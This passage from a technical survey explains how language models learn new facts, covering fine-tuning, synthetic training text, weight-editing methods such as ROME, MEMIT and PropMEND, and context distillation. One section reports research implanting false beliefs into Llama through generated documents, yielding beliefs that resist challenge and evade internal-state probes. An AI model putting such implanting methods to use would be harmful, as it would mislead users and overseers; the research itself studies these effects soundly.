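A pretrained model already has these attention patterns, but the experimenters still had trouble adding new facts. When they fine-tuned their model on new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed. A much simpler network with no attention behaved the same way, which suggests that the new facts were overwriting old ones in the feed-forward layers.

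The model also hallucinated, giving confident wrong answers about people it had never read about, which made the problem worse. This began when the model started to learn individual facts. If there are 200 possible universities, a model that knows nothing about a person should give each a probability of 1/200, for a loss of 5.3 on the right one. If it gives 90% to a wrong university and splits the rest evenly, the loss is 7.6. Fine-tuning has to undo that false confidence first, and the model's knowledge of old facts deteriorates in the meantime.

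The model was tiny and its training text was artificial, so the size of the collapse may not carry over to larger models or natural text. Zucchet and colleagues note that forgetting was slower in a study that added new facts to a large model's ordinary training data. They suspect that their own switch to training on entirely new people was more disruptive.

### Putting a whole training set in the prompt

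In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of facts with putting all the same facts in its prompt. But for the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because long prompts led to interference.

When the celebrity facts from the reversal experiments were in its prompt, the model answered reversed questions about them almost perfectly. After fine-tuning on the facts, it scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing among the four names offered. It scored below chance because it always chose names that had appeared as answers during training.

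The prompt's advantage over training was smaller on other tests. One set contained 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Another described an invented hierarchy of 110 categories in 2,200 short documents, also using nonsense words in place of real ones. The prompt still gave better results on reversals and on simple deductions, such as working out that a grud is rony if gruds are abmes and abmes are rony. Neither method did well when the model was given only the larger group a category belonged to and had to infer everything else, which resembles having a single short definition of a new entity.

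In the invented hierarchy, fine-tuning alone also did better than chance on reversals. The model may have worked them out from related facts. For example, a model that learns that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can guess that an eagle is a bird without having learned that sentence. The reversal curse may therefore be weaker for an entity that appears in many connected facts than for one with an isolated definition.

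Unfamiliar names can also make prompts less effective. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the invented celebrities' ordinary-looking names with nonsense, the model's score with all the facts in its prompt fell considerably. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on some deductions with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning. So the advantage of prompting depends on how well the model uses long prompts. These tests put a whole dataset in the prompt, which is much harder to use than one relevant definition.

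Fine-tuning can work better than prompting when the test closely resembles the training data. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught models artificial languages generated by a grammar. Fine-tuned models did better than models with 32 examples in the prompt on new strings from the language they had learned. But every training string in that study illustrates the same grammar, while a definition may be the only sentence that states its fact.

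### Writing many texts about the entity

A developer can avoid most of these problems by training on many different texts generated from the definition. Rewordings help the model link facts to the name, reversed sentences train the direction missing from the definition, and question-answer pairs train the model to produce a fact after a question. Texts that spell out consequences let it learn some inferences in advance.

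Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write such texts. The model reworded and reversed individual sentences. It also read each document alongside the whole training set and wrote down what followed from them together. Fine-tuning on the original and generated texts worked as well as putting the information in the prompt on the celebrity reversals, and often worked better on the other tests.

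This is an improvement, but the model that writes the training text now does some of the reasoning in place of the fine-tuned model. The instructions for generating that text included examples of reversed statements, so the fine-tuned model had probably seen many of the reversals it was later tested on. This approach works well if the developer can predict what people will ask, but the results are weaker evidence of how the model would handle questions that nobody anticipated.

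Park and colleagues compared several kinds of generated text for the invented news items described earlier. Most items were a single sentence, and the models produced 1,024 short conversations for each. For the 14-billion-parameter model, paraphrases did little, but text that spelled out an item's implications helped considerably. Questions and answers worked best, and came close to prompting in mathematics and coding. The model wrote questions about the item, then answered them in a separate conversation with the item in its prompt.

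The quality of the generated text and the ability of the model trained on it both mattered. Good questions written by a large model did not make up for the weakness of a very small model trained on them. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, accuracy in mathematics depended mainly on total training computation, regardless of model size. A larger model uses more computation per example, so it needed fewer examples to reach the same accuracy. Park and colleagues call this result preliminary.

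Researchers haven't settled how much text is enough. O'Neill and colleagues got most of the benefit from only 24 varied examples of a fact, even when these were just restatements and simple questions. But in the WikiDYK experiments, multi-hop scores stayed very low despite training on generated questions. Those models had to learn thousands of facts together, and a question that asks only for the stated fact gives no practice in combining it with another.

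### How accuracy grows with more text

The clearest measurements come from Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*. They started with 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has a language model list the people, places and concepts in each document, then write about how pairs and triples of them are related there. A list of 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so the model can write a great deal of text from even a short list without simply rewording the source.

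Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 455 million tokens generated by GPT-4 Turbo, about 350 times as many as in the original documents, raised its accuracy on 4,609 multiple-choice questions from 39.5% to 56.2% without access to the documents. Giving the original model the documents when it answered would have raised its score by about 21 points, so training captured about 80% of that benefit.

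Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Training on the original documents alone was ineffective, and paraphrases improved accuracy more slowly than EntiGraph did. Paraphrase generation in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) stopped at 38 million tokens, when the gap was already clear, so nobody measured how well 455 million tokens of paraphrases would have worked.

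The documents are much longer than a definition and give EntiGraph many relationships to write about. A sentence about a new television serial mentions only a few entities. The generating model can add what it knows about horror or Mark Gatiss, but the further it goes beyond the sentence, the more likely it is to invent something.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose its own ways of studying a text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on the relevant source documents scored 66% on a set of factual questions based on Wikipedia. Another such model scored 26% on FinanceBench, which tests knowledge of financial documents. Lin and colleagues report improvements of 313% and 160% over plain fine-tuning, which implies that plain fine-tuning scored about 16% and 10%. The gains are large, but 26% is still low for a model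 that has studied the documents containing the answers.

### Side effects of learning new facts

Generated text makes training more effective, but it can also change how the model answers questions about other things. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gekhman and colleagues that fine-tuning on new knowledge can increase hallucination. One reason may be that training that rewards specific answers about unfamiliar names encourages guessing. In the biography experiments, models began giving confident answers about unknown people at the same time as they learned facts about particular people.

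A model trained on new facts can also use them in answers where they don't belong, as Sun and colleagues reported in 2025. The Gemini model that kept choosing names from its training answers is a simple example, and so is GPT-Neo's drop in specificity after it learned a single definition.

One remedy is replay, which mixes old facts into the new training data. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, replay helped the model recover old knowledge and reduced the final loss, but it did not prevent the sharp initial drop. Fine-tuning on people the model already knew caused no such drop, so the damage came from learning about new people rather than from further training itself.

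The layout of the training text also matters. Park and colleagues found that putting a news item before the questions about it in the same training conversation almost completely stopped the model from learning the answers. This happens because the training loss pushes the model towards a correct token with a strength proportional to 1 minus the probability the model already gives it. If the model gives the answer a probability of 0.95 because it can read the news item a few lines earlier, the push is only about a twentieth of its maximum, and the weights hardly change. Ordinary articles and textbooks often define something and then use it, so a model trained on whole documents may learn little from many of their most useful sentences. Lampinen and colleagues got better results from generated text when they split documents into separate sentences, probably for the same reason.

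Training on an entity doesn't always make later prompts about it less useful, although it often did in Park and colleagues' experiments. When both models could retrieve the source documents, the Llama model trained on EntiGraph's text answered more questions correctly than the original model.

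## How do targeted edits write a fact into the weights, and can the model reason with it?

Targeted editing computes a weight change for a single fact, such as who runs a company, which is more direct than generating many texts and training on them. The main methods rely on a theory about where a model stores facts. They are good at making a model state a new fact but much worse at getting it to draw conclusions from that fact.

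### Feed-forward layers as a store of keys and values

A feed-forward layer uses a matrix and a nonlinear function to turn each token's internal state into a long vector k. A second matrix W turns k into an output v = Wk, which the layer adds to the token's state. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat k as a key and v as the value stored under it. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) In "Space Needle", the key at "Needle" identifies the landmark, and the value adds information about it, such as its location in Seattle.

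To test this, they took 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete and added noise to the tokens of each subject's name. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored the original internal state at one token and one layer at a time. Restoring it at the last token of the name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Feed-forward outputs accounted for much more of the recovery at that token than attention did. This is good evidence that the middle feed-forward layers help the model recall facts about a name, but it doesn't prove that each fact is stored only there.

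### ROME's rank-one update

ROME, short for rank-one model editing, changes W in one such layer so that a chosen key k produces a chosen value v. It should also disturb the old pairs as little as possible. Put the old keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and their values as the columns of V. ROME assumes that training has already made W the best least-squares fit to these pairs, which means that

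WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

The new matrix W′ has to minimise the squared error ‖W′K − V‖² while satisfying W′k = v exactly. The standard method for such a constraint introduces an unknown vector Λ, with one multiplier for each number in v, and gives

W′KKᵀ − VKᵀ = Λkᵀ.

Substituting WKKᵀ for VKᵀ and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ. C is symmetric, so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Multiplying both sides by k and requiring the result to equal v gives Λ, and the full update is

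W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The vector v − Wk is the difference between the output the editor wants and the current one. C measures how large the old keys' components are in each direction, so multiplying k by C⁻¹ shifts the change towards directions where those components are small. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that the new weights map k exactly to v. The update has rank one because it is the product of one column vector and one row vector. Nobody has the full list of old keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

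A layer with two-dimensional keys and values shows the effect. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and suppose there are five old keys, four equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1). C then has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The new key is k = (1, 1). W currently maps it to (1, 1), and the edit should change that output to v = (1, 3).

- The gap v − Wk is (0, 2).
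- C⁻¹k is (0.25, 1), and its product with k is 1.25.
- The update leaves the first row of W alone and adds (0.4, 1.6) to the second, so W′ has rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6).

The new key now gives (1, 3), as required. The output for the common old key (1, 0) moves by 0.4, from (1, 0) to (1, 0.4), and the output for the rare old key (0, 1) moves by 1.6, from (0, 1) to (0, 2.6). If the editor had ignored C, both outputs would have moved by 1, and the total squared error over the five old keys would have been 5 instead of 3.2. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so a new key usually overlaps less with any particular old one.

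ROME still has to find k and v for a real fact. For k, it runs the model on the subject's name preceded by each of 50 short random texts, then averages the keys at the name's last token. For v, it uses gradient descent to find an output at that token that makes the model complete a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" with the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the edit doesn't also change how the model describes the landmark.

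Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false statements about mostly real subjects. On GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one for practically every edit and for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that should not change, the correct answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer did about as well on the edited statement but lowered the score for similar subjects to 40.4%. ROME's results are strong, but the test only checks for the edited fact itself. The edits also work in only one direction, so teaching a model both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the reverse takes two edits.

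### Writing many facts at once

ROME's exact constraint is awkward when there are thousands of facts to add. In MEMIT, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, drop it and minimise the total squared error over old and new pairs together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this as the main difference between the two methods' objectives. If K₁ holds the new keys, V₁ their values and R = V₁ − WK₁ the gaps, the change to W is

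Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

In the two-dimensional example, this moves the output for (1, 1) only to (1, 2.11), about 56% of the way to the target. The outputs for the two old keys move by 0.22 and 0.89 instead of 0.4 and 1.6. A developer can shift this balance by giving C more or less weight.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the internal state that layer 8 should produce at the end of the name. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the missing change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After MEMIT inserted 10,000 real facts at once, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited prompts correctly, up from 26.4% before editing, and 89.7% of rephrased ones. After 10,000 ROME edits in a row, it answered only 21.0% of the edited prompts correctly.

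*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) goes further in protecting old knowledge. It collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finds the directions along which these keys have almost no component. A projection matrix P removes every other direction from the update, so that ΔPK ≈ 0 and the sampled keys keep their old values. The objective then needs no separate term to preserve them. If all five old keys in the example were (1, 0), P would allow changes only along the second direction. Adding 2 to the bottom-right entry of W would then give the new key its value (1, 3) without changing the value of the old keys. The original five keys have components along both directions, so P would be zero and no edit would be possible.

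After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, AlphaEdit's success rate was 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, but accuracy on similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee covers only keys that resemble the sample, and it holds only approximately because the method treats slightly used directions as unused. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the main scores but found that the advantage was uneven across newer model families and that performance declined after about 5,000 edits.

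### Why new entities are a hard case

A definition rarely fits the subject-relation-object form that these methods require. The *Dracula* definition contains at least three facts, about the format, the genre and the developer, and each needs its own edit. Splitting the definition also loses information about how the facts belong together.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Believe It or Not* when they used AlphaEdit for longer descriptions. They had a language model break each description into single-sentence facts and put them into the required form. One sentence was about the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passing by a surprisingly narrow margin of 52% to 48%. If it is shortened to "The amendment passed by 52%–48%", it no longer identifies the amendment. If the full context is kept, the internal state at the end of the subject also contains information about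 the surrounding words, and the edit attaches the new value to that mixture. Making many differently worded edits for each fact didn't reliably help.

ROME also works best when the model already gathers the tokens of the subject's name into a distinctive state at the last token. For a new name, that state may mostly reflect the name's familiar pieces, so an edit can also affect other names that share them. Even familiar names don't always follow this pattern. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL recalls the maker of Windows Media Player mainly from the word "Windows".

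*Dracula* has the opposite problem, because the name is already famous. ROME averages the key over random preceding text, so an edit for the television serial would probably also affect answers about the novel. ROME also penalizes changes to how the model completes "Dracula is a", which would work against the edit. That penalty makes sense when moving the Space Needle to Paris, but a definition first has to teach what kind of thing the entity is.

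New entities have one advantage, since an invented company usually has no old chief executive for the edit to replace. Every edit in CounterFact has to override an existing answer, so success there doesn't directly predict whether edits will work better or worse for new entities.

### Learning how to edit

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEND, which trains a hypernetwork to turn the gradient from ordinary fine-tuning into a better update. The method requires no assumptions about where facts are stored.

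A gradient for a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix has 100 million entries, far too many for a small network to take as input. But if a layer computes Wu for an input u, the gradient for one token is δuᵀ, where δ measures how the loss changes with the layer's output. These two vectors have only 20,000 numbers between them. MEND takes u and δ, outputs adjusted vectors ũ and δ̃, and changes the weights to

W′ = W − αδ̃ũᵀ,

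with a learned step size α. For several tokens, it adds up one such product per token. A fine-tuning step, a ROME edit and a MEND edit can therefore all be built from rank-one changes. They differ in how they choose the two vectors.

Mitchell and colleagues train the hypernetwork by applying its edit to the model and scoring the result. The score depends on how probable the edited model makes the new answer when the question is reworded, and on the KL divergence between the original and edited models on an unrelated question. This training does not reward the model for combining the new fact with other knowledge.

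Liu and colleagues' method, PropMEND, adds that reward. Its hypernetwork takes the gradient from the complete text of a fact as input, and is trained on how well the edited model answers questions that require the fact plus something else the model knows. PropMEND also edits lower layers than MEND's standard settings do. Training the hypernetwork takes a lot of compute before the first edit, but afterward PropMEND needs no generated text for each new fact.

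### Testing inference after an edit

Liu and colleagues used RippleEdit, a set of about 5,000 edits that Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built for *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The model should then include that person's profession when asked what Prince's siblings do. It should also include the new sibling when asked to name the siblings of Prince, whether the question идентifies him by his full legal name or as the founder of Paisley Park Records. Other questions check that the model's answers about Prince's real sister and mother haven't changed. Cohen and colleagues found that putting the edit in the prompt gave better overall results than the three weight-editing methods they tested.

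RippleEdit mixes recent true facts with invented changes to old ones. To avoid RippleEdit's reliance on obscure facts, Liu and colleagues wrote a second set, Controlled RippleEdit, about invented people and companies linked to well-known things. One text introduces Adam Jacobson, who was born in the United States, worked in South Korea and retired to China. One test question is what currency is used in the country where Jacobson was born. This is close to teaching a new entity from a definition, and the model already knows the other fact it needs, the currency of the United States.

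The table gives the percentage of answers that a judging model accepted. The RippleEdit results are for Llama 3.2 1B, and the controlled results are for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The invented entities are new to the model in every case, so "unseen" refers only to question types and real-world things that were absent from PropMEND's training.

| Method | RippleEdit, answer stated in fact | RippleEdit, answer not stated | Controlled, familiar | Controlled, unseen things | Controlled, unseen question types | Controlled, both unseen |
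|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.6 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Full continued training | 76.0 | 7.8 | 12.0 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| MEND | 64.5 | 8.2 | 12.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| Fact prepended | 36.7 | 22.4 | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

PropMEND matched prepending the fact to the prompt on RippleEdit's harder questions and on controlled questions of types seen in training. No other method that changes weights came close. But when both the entities and the question types were unseen, its score fell to 17.7%, compared with 51.9% for prepending. Its hypernetwork seems to have learned to prepare a model for certain kinds of inference, such as going from a country to its currency, more than to make a fact generally usable.

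Further experiments support that reading. When Liu and colleagues trained a smaller version of PropMEND on reworded questions instead of inference questions, its score on familiar cases dropped from 56.7% to 10.6%. With 30,000 training examples instead of 4,000 and a hypernetwork about 20 times larger, PropMEND reached 98.5% on familiar cases, but only 17.8% when everything was unseen. More data of the same kind evidently won't fix the failure on unseen cases, though a much wider range of question types might.

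The RippleEdit tie also calls for some caution. On questions whose answers should not have changed, PropMEND raised the model's accuracy from 27.7% to 35.4% when the fact didn't contain the answer. Teaching one fact shouldn't improve unrelated answers, so part of the gain probably comes from general practice with this kind of question. Liu and colleagues tested only single edits and short answers, and in early trials longer answers tended to get worse.

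### Edits that a mask can undo

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for why edited facts are hard to reason with. The researchers looked for a fixed set of positions in the edited weights that would undo many different edits when set to zero. They trained this mask on 3,000 CounterFact edits and tested it on 1,700 others, using GPT-2 XL, a Llama model and a Qwen model.

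For each combination of model and editing method, a single mask covering 4.5–15.3% of one edited layer made the original answer once again more probable than the new one for 68–82% of unseen edits. ROME and MEMIT therefore had not erased those old facts.

The experimenters traced the effect to attention. On GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit increased the edited layer's contribution to the new answer about 35-fold, and attention in later layers focused heavily on that signal. Later feed-forward layers behaved much as before. The mask removed the excess attention. Applying the mask during editing cut ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%, which suggests that ROME depends heavily on the attention the mask removes.

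Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits suppress old knowledge instead of overwriting it, which is why related facts don't change. If a model learns that Lyon is the capital of France but keeps everything it had connected to Paris, its answers are likely to be inconsistent. But suppression can't be the whole explanation. Adam Jacobson is an invented person, so the model has no earlier birthplace to suppress, yet MEMIT reached only 16.0% on questions about such entities, compared with 63.1% for prepending the new information to the prompt. In that case, the edit more likely produces a strong signal for the words "the U.S." in answer to one kind of prompt, without making the country available for a second step of reasoning.

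However, *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) describes a way to reverse either one or 50 chosen edits out of 100 while trying to keep the rest. So edits must also leave traces specific to each fact, alongside whatever they have in common.

### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Slocum and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with prompting and with training on generated documents, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. They implanted 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to claims that contradict basic physics. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, rather than the usual 350 °F.

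For the training method, a language model wrote about 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the false fact as true, which cost around $80 per fact. The experimenters then trained a LoRA adapter on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the most effective one.

The first test measured whether the fact affected other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and document training both did well, except on the most absurd facts. AlphaEdit did poorly, often teaching the model one piece of the description without connecting it to the others.

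The difference between the methods grew when the experimenters challenged the model. They either told it that it had recently learned something false and should rely on common sense, or had another model argue against the fact over several turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while models trained on documents usually defended it. Variety in the documents mattered, as in the training experiments described earlier. With the number of documents fixed, paraphrases of one description were enough for direct questions, but varied documents worked much better for questions about the fact's consequences.

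In its simplest form, document training also led models to bring up the implanted fact when answering only distantly related questions. Adding the web pages reduced this, and so did starting every training document with a special marker, which lets the model associate mentioning the fact with the marker.

### What false facts can show about new entities

Researchers favor false facts because the model can't have learned them already, and because having an old answer to compare against makes it easy to see whether an update worked. False facts are useful for comparing how far different methods spread a fact. AlphaEdit's failure in these tests is evidence against using it for multi-sentence definitions.

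The robustness results apply less well to new entities. A model that abandons a false cake temperature when told to use common sense is behaving sensibly, since its weights contain good evidence for 350 °F. The weights contain little evidence either way about a new phone or an unknown director, so these experiments don't show that a model would abandon a true definition in its prompt. That risk is greater when true news sounds unlikely or a user insists that a real product doesn't exist.

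The closest category in the study is false news from after the model's cutoff, such as a claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Document training worked well for this category. In a test on a smaller Llama model, simple classifiers applied to its internal states couldn't distinguish any of these implanted facts from true ones. But the original model already treated many of the false versions as plausible, because the real events were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. That leaves less room for any method to show an improvement. Indonesia and BRICS are also familiar names, so even this category tests new facts about known entities, and gives little evidence about whether a model can build up knowledge around a name absent from its training data.

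## Can a model be trained to act as if the definition were in its prompt?

A model usually makes better use of a definition in its prompt than of the same definition in its training data. Context distillation uses the model with the definition in its prompt as a teacher. The student is the same model without the definition, and training changes the student's weights until its predictions resemble the teacher's. Alignment researchers had used this method to train a fixed prompt into a model before Padmanabhan and colleagues applied it to new entities in 2023.

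### Imitating a copy that has read the definition

They first had a language model write five continuations of an entity's definition, each up to 40 tokens long. If a continuation lacked the entity's name, they added it at the front. For ChatGPT, which was a new entity at the time, a continuation might read "ChatGPT can respond to natural language questions".

The teacher reads the definition d followed by a continuation c, while the student reads only c. If c has n tokens and the entity's name ends at token ℓ, the loss is

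L = (1/(n − ℓ)) Σ KL( p_T(· | d, c₁, …, cⱼ₋₁) ‖ p_S(· | c₁, …, cⱼ₋₁) ),

where the sum runs over positions j from ℓ + 1 to n, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's next-token distributions. Training changes only the student.

The sum starts after the name because nothing in the student's input identifies the entity until then. For example, if a continuation begins "One popular chatbot is ChatGPT", the definition makes the teacher more likely to mention chatbots from the first word. A student trained to match this would become more likely to mention chatbots at the start of any sentence.

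After "ChatGPT can", suppose the student gives "respond" a probability of 0.05 and the teacher gives it 0.30, and that both divide the rest among other tokens in the same proportions. The divergence at this position is 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.05) + 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.95), or about 0.32. The push on the student's score for "respond" is proportional to the difference between the two probabilities, 0.25, and it disappears once the student also reaches 0.30. (Padmanabhan and colleagues flattened both distributions somewhat before comparing them, which gives unlikely tokens more influence.)

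Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentence would push the probability of "respond", and of every other word, towards 1, whether or not the definition supports that word. This is a problem because small models often invent facts. NewJeans is defined only as a South Korean girl group formed by ADOR, but GPT-Neo continued the definition with a claim that the group was formed in 2013 by two other companies. Fine-tuning would teach the student that date. In distillation, the definition gives the teacher no information about the year, so the teacher's and student's distributions should be similar at that point and the student should learn little from it.

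To see which tokens the model learns from, Padmanabhan and colleagues compared the probabilities GPT-Neo gave to tokens with and without the definition. Probabilities usually rose most for words that appear in the definition. They also rose for some words the definition only implies, such as "Dhaka" after a definition that mentions Bangladesh.

### How much of the gap it closed in 2023

The main test used 1,000 Wikipedia sentences about 153 entities from the 2022 part of Entity Cloze By Date. The table gives perplexities.

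| Method | GPT-Neo (1.3B) | LLaMA-2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.0 | 8.6 |
| Full fine-tuning on the definition | 28.5 | 9.0 |
| Distillation, continuations by the model itself | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| Distillation, continuations by GPT-3.5 | 25.3 | 7.8 |
| Definition prepended | 21.9 | 7.2 |

With continuations written by GPT-3.5, distillation recovered 5.7 of the 9.1 points that GPT-Neo gained from having the definition prepended, about 63%. For LLaMA-2, it recovered 0.8 of 1.4 points, about 57%. When the models wrote their own continuations, distillation recovered 55% and 43% respectively, so most of the benefit didn't depend on a stronger model. Perplexity on unrelated sentences fell slightly. LLaMA-2 is a weaker test of new entities because its training text runs to August 2022.

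Padmanabhan and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-Neo on the definition and GPT-3.5's continuations, which left perplexity at 28.9. This is weaker evidence for distillation over ordinary training on the same text than it looks, because they kept the definition in front of each continuation during fine-tuning. That layout almost stopped learning in Park and colleagues' experiments, so removing the definition would have made the baseline fairer.

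On Entity Inferences, distillation with GPT-3.5's continuations brought GPT-Neo to 65.9%, compared with 57.7% for fine-tuning on the definition and 60.0% for prepending it. Distillation reduced specificity by 1.6 points, compared with about 16 for fine-tuning. Some of the gain over prepending could have come from extra facts in the continuations, because GPT-3.5's training data ran to June 2021 and may have covered some of the real programmes and disasters in this test set. With its own continuations, GPT-Neo reached 61.8%. GPT2-XL reached 58.2% with its own continuations, below the 62.9% from plain fine-tuning, but with less damage to other entities.

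### Swapping the definition or the continuations

Some of the improvement could come from training the model to write Wikipedia-like sentences. To check this, the researchers replaced parts of GPT-Neo's training data with data about other entities.

| Definition | Continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | – | 31.0 |
| Another entity's | Correct | 33.6 |
| Correct | Other entities' | 28.9 |
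| Correct | Other entities', with the right name in front | 26.7 |
| Correct | Correct | 25.3 |

Training with the wrong definition made the model worse than no training. With the right definition, unrelated sentences still produced three quarters of the full gain when the entity's name preceded them. So the continuations are useful mainly as text on which the definition changes the teacher's predictions, and their content matters less.

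More varied continuations helped. With ten updates in total, training on ten different continuations gave a perplexity of 23.5, while repeating one continuation ten times gave 25.3. Oddly, 25.3 is also the perplexity in the main result, which used 25 updates on five continuations.

Distillation may also do more than teach new facts. It lowered GPT-Neo's perplexity from 37.0 to 34.5 for famous subjects such as Eminem and SpaceX. These subjects were already in the model's training data, so the definition probably made existing knowledge easier to retrieve.

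### Up to 150 entities in one run

The same method can teach several entities together. Padmanabhan and colleagues pooled the continuations for 10 to 150 entities, shuffled them and trained one student on the mixture. Distillation remained better than MEMIT, which raised perplexity on the target sentences when it inserted more than 25 entities at a time. Neither method hurt unrelated predictions on GPT2-XL, but distillation hurt them on GPT-Neo. Because the student learned all the entities together, the test doesn't show what happens when they arrive one after another.

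Distillation did worse at inserting false statements. After 150 CounterFact edits on GPT2-XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 79.3% of cases and 68.0% of rephrased ones, compared with 100% and 95.3% for ROME. On questions about similar subjects, distillation lowered the score from 53.7% to 22.8%, and ROME lowered it to 13.8%. This version of the test puts the false statement before each question, which makes it harder than the one Meng and colleagues used for ROME. Padmanabhan and colleagues suspect that blatantly false statements cause more side effects than true statements about new entities. It may also matter that the loss doesn't reward the student for giving a false answer a higher probability than its teacher does.

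*AutoDataBench* (2026) applies a question-and-answer version of this approach to Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model whose base was trained only on English text published before 1931. Other language models write the training examples, and the benchmark then tests Talkie on 1,000 facts from the 1930s to the 2020s.

### Training on the student's own answers

In the 2023 method, the student learns to continue text written by a model that had the definition in its prompt. When the student later answers a question, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this mismatch by training the student on its own answers. The student first answers a prompt without the extra information. The teacher is then given that information, the prompt and the student's answer, and training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's at every token of that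 answer.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, write the loss for one answer y to a prompt x as

L = (1/|y|) Σ KL( p_S(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_T(· | d, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ),

averaged over answers that the student generates. Besides the source of the text, the order of the two distributions has changed. The 2023 loss uses forward KL, which weights differences by the teacher's probabilities. This one uses reverse KL, which weights them by the student's.

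Ye and colleagues didn't test facts about new entities. The teacher's prompt contained either lessons from earlier attempts at mathematics problems and text games, or long instructions for medical or safety questions. On mathematics, Qwen3-8B scored 75.0% unaided, 77.6% with the lessons in its prompt, 78.5% after distillation on the teacher's text and 79.7% after on-policy distillation. Ye and colleagues point out that the student practised on problems the prompted model was never given, which helps explain why it scored higher. A typical lesson is that modular arithmetic often reveals repeating patterns. The model had presumably learned that already and needed a prompt to use it, which is a different problem from learning a new fact, such as who made a television serial.

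### Why reverse KL can miss a new fact

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, trained a teacher on 809 questions and answers about things that entered the news in 2026. The teacher answered 84.55% of them correctly. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student answered 11.25% correctly before on-policy distillation with reverse KL on the same questions, and 9.64% afterward. By contrast, the same procedure with a mathematics teacher raised the student's score on competition problems from 17.41% to 23.88%.

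To see why, suppose the teacher gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, the student gives it 0.0001, and both divide the rest in the same proportions. Forward KL pushes up the student's score for that token with a strength of about 0.9, the difference between the two probabilities. With reverse KL, the push is multiplied by the student's probability and comes to about 0.001, roughly 800 times weaker. Training with reverse KL therefore mostly teaches the student to avoid its current wrong guesses, without pointing it clearly to the right answer. Ye and colleagues sum over only the student's 256 most probable tokens, a shortcut that could make this worse because the name of an unknown director may not be among them.

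Tang and Yang tested this explanation with artificial facts, using random tables that map pairs of digits to a digit. The answers follow no rule, so a student can't work them out. Switching from reverse to forward KL raised accuracy on tables the student had not seen before from 10.95% to 54.10% for Qwen3-4B, and from 32.95% to 94.10% for Gemma-2-2B. These scores were almost the same whether the student or the teacher had written the text.

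This is good evidence about the loss, but the teacher learned the facts by fine-tuning and had no definition in its prompt. Tang and Yang also didn't try forward KL on the 2026 questions.

### A near tie with the prompt on recent disasters

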